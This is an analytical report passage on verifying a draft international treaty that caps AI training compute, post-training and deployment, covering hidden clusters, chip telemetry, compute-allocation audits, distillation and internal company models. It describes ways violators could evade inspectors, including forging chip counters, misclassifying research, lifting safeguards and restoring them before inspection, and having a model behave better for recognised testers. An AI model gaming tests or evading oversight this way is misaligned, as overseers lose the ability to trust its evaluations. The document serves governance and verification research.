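How easy a violation is to detect depends heavily on how far the violator wants to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues give rough judgments of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. They assume an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its top 8-bit speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The time a run would take is its total operations divided by this speed and by the number of chips.

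| H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |

These times are probably too short. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips in just under two months, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of the assumed speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need nearly six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

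Even so, a violator could break the draft's ban with a cluster that intelligence agencies might miss. They would probably find the cluster needed for a training run a hundred times larger, unless the violator used a smaller one and let it run for years. The British Admiralty similarly expected that navies could hide small excesses in warship tonnage but not large ones. Navies, however, could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent, whereas a hidden AI cluster could exceed its limit several times over.

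How much a small excess matters depends on how close the limit is to what is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below that level to be safe with current methods, and they wanted some margin for better algorithms.

The limit on post-training is much easier to exceed without being detected. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days under the same optimistic assumption. The draft forbids using undeclared chips in this way, but inspectors would have no routine access to them.

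Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run could be split among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues consider only how to verify the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which is far above the draft's threshold of 16 chips.

### What the chips are doing

Verifiers must establish where the chips are, what they are used for and how much computation they perform. For large clusters, location is the easiest of these to establish. If governments let them in, inspectors could begin almost at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras.

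Remote checks would be less intrusive. A chip could respond to signals from servers in several known places, and the delays would show roughly where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart explain that this would work only if the chip could protect the secret key that identifies it, which probably requires better security than current chips have.

It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Training changes a model's internal numbers, while *inference*, running a finished model to produce output, leaves them unchanged, but both consist mainly of the same kind of arithmetic. Power measurements might distinguish them when an operator cooperates, but Scher and Thiergart think the measurements would probably be hard to rely on against a government trying to deceive inspectors.

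AI chips do not keep a reliable record. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. Soviet missile telemetry was more reliable in this respect, because it had to be accurate enough for the Soviets' own engineers to use.

Inspectors could instead rerun a random sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. They would need the model, data and code, which companies and governments especially want to protect. The sample would therefore have to run in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The transparency–security trade-off here is as severe as any in nuclear arms control.

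Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while an answer to a customer is usually short text. Inspectors could limit each group of, say, 128 chips to an outside connection too slow for training across groups. They would then have to check the cables but not read any code. The method depends on how developers train models today, though, and Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve.

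Inspectors can estimate how much computing is unaccounted for partly by subtraction. The number of chips multiplied by the hours in a month gives the most work a data centre could have done. Inspectors subtract the work they have verified and the time they know the chips were idle, then check whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden training run. The result will be wrong if they have misidentified any of the work.

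The weakest step in verification is establishing what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart count it among the core difficulties and say most of the methods they examine need years of research before anyone could use them. Hidden clusters are also a serious problem, but a shortage of chips outside the monitoring system would limit their number and size.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and spying. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that violators can get around the chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

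The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal those accomplices are. SIPRI made the same point when it doubted that the Soviet Union could hide 500 missiles. A forbidden training run might need far fewer people, especially if AI systems did much of the work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and finds that many agreements seem verifiable without speculative advances in technology. But it also says that existing hardware would be enough for only some of them and that others would require major investment in new infrastructure, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Little of that infrastructure is in place today for a government that wants to verify a training limit.

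More recent work has done little to change this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the Safe AI Forum, discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure and concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

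The draft treaty has the same fallback. If its technical body could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. A data centre without power is like an empty silo, and outsiders could check it fairly easily by its heat and electricity use. Switching the chips off would be enormously expensive, because they also serve ordinary customers.

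Some researchers would start by verifying that chips run only permitted, finished models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort into this. Checking that training stays below a limit is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. A treaty with thresholds like the draft's would eventually need either this check or inspectors at every permitted training run.

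*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or the share of compute that went to training, is too little to rule out covert development. It calls for evidence of each piece of work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how to collect such evidence by tapping the connections between chips and analysing the data in a protected environment, which would release only a disclosure in an agreed format. If this system worked, it would play a role in AI agreements similar to that of the factory-gate sensor in verifying limits on intermediate-range missiles.

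### How companies divide their compute

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has made a related proposal to check how companies divide their compute among different kinds of work. The proposal is meant to slow AI development and would start with voluntary disclosure by companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to confirm both that the visible compute was doing what the company claimed and that no compute was hidden. Almost any rule short of switching off the chips needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

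*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the person or account responsible and the model or data involved. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. The company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, research to increase capabilities takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers takes 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

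A government or a group of companies could then cap the first share. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They do not think that would be enough to prevent disaster, but they hope governments would use the time to agree on something more durable.

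Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure. This is a reasoned guess, since no company has tried the system under a cap.

If the 6 per cent is a share of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 21 per cent. That is two-fifths more than the 15 per cent cap, but less than a third of the 64 per cent in the example. An error of this size would be tolerable for a rule intended to slow a company down.

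A 6 per cent error would be much too large for a ban on individual training runs. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the error would leave 432,000 unexplained. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, those hours provide 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50 per cent more than the banned amount. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, they provide nearly half the banned amount, so a violator would need a little over two months to reach it. The same percentage error leaves more compute unexplained in larger data centres, even though these are the easiest to find.

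Dean and Larsen worry most about two ways of defeating the system: using compute from outside the company and misclassifying capabilities research as something else. They find both troubling because either can happen without anybody setting out to deceive. They do not directly compare these with hiding chips, though outside compute raises a similar problem for auditors.

That is especially plausible for misclassification. An experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more useful, and the paper acknowledges that it has no crisp definition of capabilities research. A manager under pressure to meet a cap could honestly resolve every doubtful case in the company's favour. Hiding chips is more deliberate, because somebody has to buy them, find them a building and keep both out of the accounts. The Ecuadorian companies that invented costs likewise preferred to put them under a vague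 heading.

The proposal's main defence is a random sample. Each disclosure would describe, for example, 30 projects that the company had classified as not increasing capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. A mislabelled project using a tenth of that compute would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.9³⁰), while one using a thousandth would have a 3 per cent chance. If auditors could recognise a mislabelled project when they saw it, they would probably find a single large deception, but not hundreds of small misjudgments.

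### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls provide the closest thing to evidence of how people respond to a limit on AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached a set computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, introduced in 2023, was an H100 with its data exchange cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both chips were lawful, and Nvidia sold them openly. In treaty terms, Washington would place their design closer to circumvention and Nvidia would place it closer to lawful substitution.

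Washington evidently thought the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the rule. In October 2023 it dropped the data threshold and based the control on computing performance, which meant the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, which is particularly useful for running finished models.

Differences in observability cannot explain Nvidia's choices, because anyone who bought a chip could test either quantity. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia gave up the feature that was worth less to its customers. This supports the rival explanation that people exceed, or in this case keep, whatever is most valuable to them. The H20 also looks like a real case of shift, since Nvidia moved its design effort to another quantity within months of a tighter limit on the first, which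 is faster than governments usually redesign weapons.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and their slower data exchange did not prevent a run of three times the draft treaty's limit. Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips may therefore accomplish little if the limit is only moderately below what the best hardware allows. Slowing the links could still work, but inspectors would need a limit far below 400 gigabytes a second. The draft treaty also measures clusters by computing performance alone, so 107 H20s count as fewer than 16 H100s, even though the H20s have several times as much memory.

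### Value, observability and substitutes

Training compute is very valuable to a violator, but it is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. When European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, used 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and larger runs reliably produced more capable models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that this relationship has been breaking down, although pre-training compute is still a primary driver of capability.

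The observability of training compute is high for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, uncertain at around 1,000 and low below 100. It is also low inside data centres that inspectors already know about, until they have a reliable way to tell one kind of work from another. A government confident that rivals could not examine its workloads would therefore have little reason to build a secret data centre, which would be riskier and more expensive than misusing a declared one.

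Compute also has good substitutes. A developer can get more from each operation with better algorithms, further training of an existing model, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). All of these still need some chips, so monitoring chips would restrain them to a degree, as it does with complements. But many need far fewer chips than training a new model, and a company can change its training methods in weeks, without waiting for new hardware. Stricter checks on large training runs would probably push developers towards these substitutes.

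## Model size and post-training improvement

Developers barred from large training runs can still choose how big a model to build and how much to improve it after training. The draft treaty sets no limit on a model's size, but it caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its cap on training a new model.

### How to count a model's parameters

Model size is usually measured by the number of *parameters*, the values that a developer sets through training and then stores in a file. A limit on parameters is plausible. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a law drafted by Chinese scholars in 2024 that would have identified advanced models by compute, parameters or scale of use.

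Parameters also help determine training compute. Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule works only if we count the parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sections, so only about 37 billion are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the active parameters, which is about right. Using the total instead gives 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. But the chips running the model have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

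A treaty could cap either active or total parameters. A cap on active parameters would let developers add as many idle experts as they had memory for, while a cap on total parameters would penalise a design that saves computing. The Washington naval powers faced a similar choice over whether to count fuel in a ship's tonnage, as American ships needed more of it than Italian ones.

Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat compression. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the file size, usually with some loss of quality. A product can also keep much of its knowledge in a searchable database outside the model, or combine several small models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that it is becoming unclear what counts as a single, separate model. A carefully written treaty could settle each of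 these points, but each choice would favour some developers' designs over others.

### What outsiders can infer about size

An inspector with access to the file could count the parameters in minutes. Without it, outsiders have to work from how the model behaves.

The speed at which a model generates text is one clue to its size. To produce a token for a single user, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second. DeepSeek-V3's active parameters take up 37 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits, so each chip's memory bandwidth could supply at most about 90 tokens a second (3,350 ÷ 37). Because operators spread a model over many chips and serve many users together, speed is only a loose guide to the number of active parameters and almost no guide to the total. This method doesn't work for a model that its developer never offers to the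 public.

A model file is easy to move and, unlike a missile silo, can't be counted by satellite. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and thinks a government could probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

Test scores can also help identify false declarations. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. The British constructor who doubted *Mogami*'s declared weight applied the same reasoning to its guns and speed. But a cruiser of the 1930s could not get much lighter without losing guns, speed or strength. AI developers have repeatedly made models much smaller without losing much performance on tests, so a surprisingly good score is weaker evidence of a false declaration than the cruiser's guns and speed were.

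### Small models that learn from large ones

An important way of doing this is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model answers questions or writes explanations and a smaller "student" model trains on the results. Sometimes the student is also trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, its teacher model, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving from reusing models at up to about tenfold. Their examples mostly date from 2019 to 2023, and the student model's compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

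More recent comparisons reflect distillation combined with better data and methods, so they show how close small models come to large ones but not how much distillation contributed. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has about an eighth as many and used roughly the same training compute, but it does substantially better on a broad multiple-choice test. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* noted in 2024 that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key tests after 18 months. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

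Even leading companies do not always build bigger models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Small models do better on narrow tests than on varied work. Erben and colleagues describe a set of school mathematics problems that once took a model of about 34 billion parameters to solve well. Specialised training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent, and even a 125-million-parameter model reached 63 per cent. But they add that smaller models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across different kinds of reasoning, and some researchers put the minimum for broad reasoning at around 1.6 billion parameters. Developers can also train models for the tests themselves. The evidence suggests that small models reach the test scores of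 large ones a year or two later, but do not fully replace the large models available by then. A cap on size would therefore delay a capability more than prevent it.

Distillation also makes compute harder to count, because someone has to decide whether to add the teacher's inference to the student's total. Erben and colleagues would include the compute used to produce probabilities for a particular student, but not the compute used to generate ordinary text that other developers could reuse. The EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards its threshold. Both rules are defensible, but they could give very different totals for the same student.

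Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a teacher above the limit, never releases it, and sells only the student. Training that teacher would violate the draft treaty. But the draft would let people keep using the many existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. These models could also serve as teachers, and negotiators cannot easily remove them.

### How much post-training adds

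Post-training covers several methods. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Developers can also improve results without changing the parameters. They can give the model tools, such as a web browser, let it reason for longer before it answers, or write *scaffolding*, a program that divides a task among copies of the model and feeds the results back.

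*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares post-training methods by their "compute-equivalent gain". If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent, and reaching 70 without it would have taken five times the original training compute, the gain is 5.

| Method | Added training compute | Computing per answer | Compute-equivalent gain |
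|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | Unchanged | About 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | 0.1% | Unchanged | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Scaffolding for an agent | None | 80 times | Over 10 on a coding test |
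| Prompting to think step by step | None | 10 times | Over 9 on many tests |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | 0.05% | 200 times | Over 26 on a mathematics test |

For the model with tools, fine-tuning added 0.1 per cent to the training computation and improved test results as much as at least 19 further training runs would have. On those tests, each operation of fine-tuning therefore did as much as about 19,000 operations of ordinary training (19 ÷ 0.001). But the gains applied to particular tests, whereas a larger training run improves performance on almost all tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. We also can't multiply the gains from different methods together, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

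The biggest change since then has been the growth of reinforcement learning. Companies use it to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on three science and mathematics tests.

This method uses far more compute than the earlier ones. Erben and colleagues report that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, or a quarter as much as pre-training. If R1 also gained about tenfold, each operation of post-training was worth roughly 36 of ordinary training (9 ÷ 0.25). This figure combines a gain measured on some models with an outside estimate for another, so only its rough size is meaningful. Post-training no longer took a negligible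 amount of compute, but by this estimate it was still far more efficient than ordinary training.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast post-training is improving. Epoch AI says companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

### Sixteen chips for ten weeks

The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s together without a declaration, so it matters how much post-training they could do. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would perform 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval. They would take ten times as long, a little over 10 weeks, to reach the post-training cap, and about 104 weeks to reach the cap on new models.

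These estimates assume that the chips run without interruption and that the whole run uses 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 at about a third of the assumed speed. At that rate, the 10 weeks would become seven months and the two years would become six years.

The ten-week figure also assumes that the model fits in the chips' memory. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes, barely enough to run one of the largest open models. Training every parameter in the standard way takes several times more memory than running the model. Developers can save memory by training only a small part of the model, though this may achieve less. The ten-week figure is therefore most realistic for models well below the largest size.

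How much post-training 10²³ FLOP allows depends on the method. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²³ FLOP, which is the cap, so most 2023 methods would fit under it. Many would need less than the 10²² FLOP that the draft leaves unmonitored.

The cap restricts larger efforts much more. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model, more than three times the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. If post-training accounted for 20 per cent of that, it took 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times the cap and would take sixteen chips about 19 months. Even at 5 per cent, R1's post-training would have taken twice the cap.

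The draft would thus have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1 in the way it did, but would have let almost anyone fine-tune V3 for a specialised task. It would do less to stop someone from copying the result. Erben and colleagues note that small models can learn step-by-step reasoning through fairly modest fine-tuning, and reasoning models that could teach them are already available.

### A threshold that weakens each year

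These calculations use the methods of 2025, but better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, a trend researchers call *algorithmic progress*. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, based on a study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

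Threefold a year may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from an older study. Such estimates mostly leave out post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds another factor of three a year, which would bring the total to ninefold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, though its author would not be surprised by anything from two- to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published only a month after the institute's draft treaty, gives 16- or 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

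The choice of rate makes a great difference to how long the draft's numbers would last if progress continued.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²³ FLOP does what 10²⁴ does today | Years until 10²² FLOP does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Once 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as the treaty's current limit allows, 16 undeclared chips could do it in a week. Tighter monitoring of large data centres would not help prevent this.

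The high estimates are somewhat doubtful because they rely on a few models whose training compute is often a guess, and because a developer that trains its models for the tests will appear to have made more progress than it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much more capable models became each year on a similar amount of compute, and its highest estimate was sixteen times its lowest.

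Progress may also depend more on compute than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. In small experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, someone with a few chips gets less from new methods than a large company does, and a cap on compute slows progress as well as training.

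I would not rest a treaty on this finding, which extrapolates from tiny models to ones at least 100,000 times larger.

Epoch AI also points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

### Restricting research

Because a fixed threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Their draft covers work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, helps spread training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. The treaty's technical body would divide this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned one. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, partly because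 progress can be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

Checking such a ban means tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors would also check that declared training runs above 10²² FLOP used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

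A research programme is still much harder to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a new approach to AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware. Soviet biological weapons research employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden until a defector described it. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, even to show that they contain nothing forbidden. Barnett also says that tracking human researchers will achieve far less once AI systems can do the research.

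The boundary of the ban is also uncertain. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet its commentary says the research ban should cover better inference algorithms. A programmer who writes an unusually good scaffold for an office assistant could reasonably claim to be developing an application.

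### Gaps in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for similar gaps in three sets of rules: a 2023 US executive order, the EU's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed. President Trump has since revoked the executive order, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. Most of what Pistillo and Villalobos describe is circumvention, as this report uses the term, because the developer complies with the wording of the rules.

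The executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then continued training it and called that fine-tuning. The AI Act closes this gap by counting cumulative compute. Reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can save up to about nine-tenths of the compute. Adding parameters to a trained model saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch.

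Inference leaves the widest gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. A company with millions of customers could not afford that, but a government with a few very important questions might. However, Barnett notes that inference on a dangerous scale may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

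The draft treaty handles fine-tuning better than the executive order did, because it treats any further training of an older model as post-training. But its cap applies to each run, and its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model count together toward the cap. The treaty also does not limit inference with existing models.

Defenders of compute limits can fairly reply that the kind of reinforcement learning that matters most now needs a lot of compute itself. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* cites OpenAI's statement that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1. A developer trying to advance the frontier this way would soon need a cluster large enough for inspectors to find.

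Monitors would find the chips used for reinforcement learning but might not recognise the work as training, because the model spends much of its time attempting problems, which is inference. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to 1. Erben and colleagues would count both as training, since the moves were useful only for training that system. But a monitor that classified each chip's activity separately could mistake more than 99 per cent of the computation in such a run for ordinary use. Copies of a model can also attempt problems with little communication between them, so slow connections between groups of chips would hinder this work less than they would pre-training.

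The reply therefore works well where inspectors can account for all the computing in a data centre, and poorly where they only look for the usual signs of training. It does not apply to small fine-tuning runs.

### Value, observability and substitutes compared

| Quantity | Value to a violator | Observability | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Moderate | Very high with the file, low without it | Many, including distillation, more training data and longer reasoning |
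| Small-scale post-training | High for particular tasks | Very low | Tools, scaffolding and prompting |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | High for reasoning | High for the amount of compute, low for its purpose | Distillation from an existing reasoning model |

A cap on model size would probably lead to little outright cheating, even though outsiders could seldom detect violations. Developers have so many lawful ways to get more from a small model that few would need to break the rule. Interwar warship designers also tried to fit as much as they could into 10,000 tons, but they ran out of lawful ways to save weight much sooner.

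Violations are more likely in post-training, which is valuable and, below the scale of a large cluster, almost invisible from outside. The cap is exact and leaves little room for honest disagreement about whether a single run exceeds it, so a developer who wanted to go well beyond it would have to break the rule knowingly. How far the developer could go would depend on the chips available. Sixteen chips could reach the cap in a few months but would need years to go far past it.

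Post-training also needs a good model to start from. Davidson and colleagues found that many methods only became effective on sufficiently large models, which makes post-training and the original training complements. Better checks on large training runs should therefore reduce what a violator can gain from secret post-training, but only for future models. Anyone can already download many models trained above the draft's limit, and no treaty can withdraw them.

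## Deployment scope and use inside AI companies

A treaty could also limit a finished model's *deployment scope*, meaning who may use it, for what tasks, in how many copies and with what safeguards. Negotiators could limit each of these separately, and outsiders can see much more of some than of others.

| Possible limit | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The model's name, release date, price and behaviour | Very little |
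| Use inside the company | Results the company announces, accounts from staff | Which models staff use, and for what |
| Military or intelligence use | Agreements that either side announces | The tasks |
| Number of copies | The most that the chips could run | How many are running |
| Permitted tasks | What the public version refuses to do | What users actually ask for |
| Safeguards | How the public version responds to tests | Safeguards on other versions |

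A company can hardly release a model to the public in secret, because customers have to know about it to use it. A ban on releasing certain models would therefore be about as easy to check as a limit on the number of battleships.

The number of copies of a model running at once is hard to verify, like the number of warheads on a missile force. Sixteen H100s are barely enough to run one copy of one of the largest open models, so a data centre with 10,000 could run at most 625 copies. An outsider who knows the number of chips can calculate this maximum but not how many copies are running. Each copy can also answer many users at once, so even an exact count would be a poor measure of how much work the model does.

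Anyone can test the public version of a model by asking it to do something forbidden. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests would miss deployments that aren't public, such as a large disinformation operation. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers, perhaps by their internet addresses, and make the model behave better for them.

### One model with two access policies

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

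An earlier pair of models, released in June, followed the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

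An AI company can give a customer much more dangerous abilities by lifting a model's safeguards, without training anything. Checking limits on training compute, model size and post-training would not reveal the change. To detect it, an inspector would have to see the customer list and the software that screens requests. Because only software changes, the company can restore the safeguards before an inspector arrives, whereas Japan needed a shipyard to put larger guns on the cruiser *Mogami*.

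### Use inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. One option under debate is to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

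In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a model for release takes work on safeguards, product design and legal questions, which slows research. A leading company may also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. A treaty that limited public release but not internal use would strengthen these incentives to keep the best models internal, and doing so would be lawful substitution.

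The best outside evidence on internal use comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Different analyses of the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so an inspector who watched only training compute would have missed its main cause.

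METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The trade-off between transparency and security thus arose even though Anthropic had let the evaluators in voluntarily, and a rival government's inspectors could expect to see less.

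Some questions also remain open even with good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

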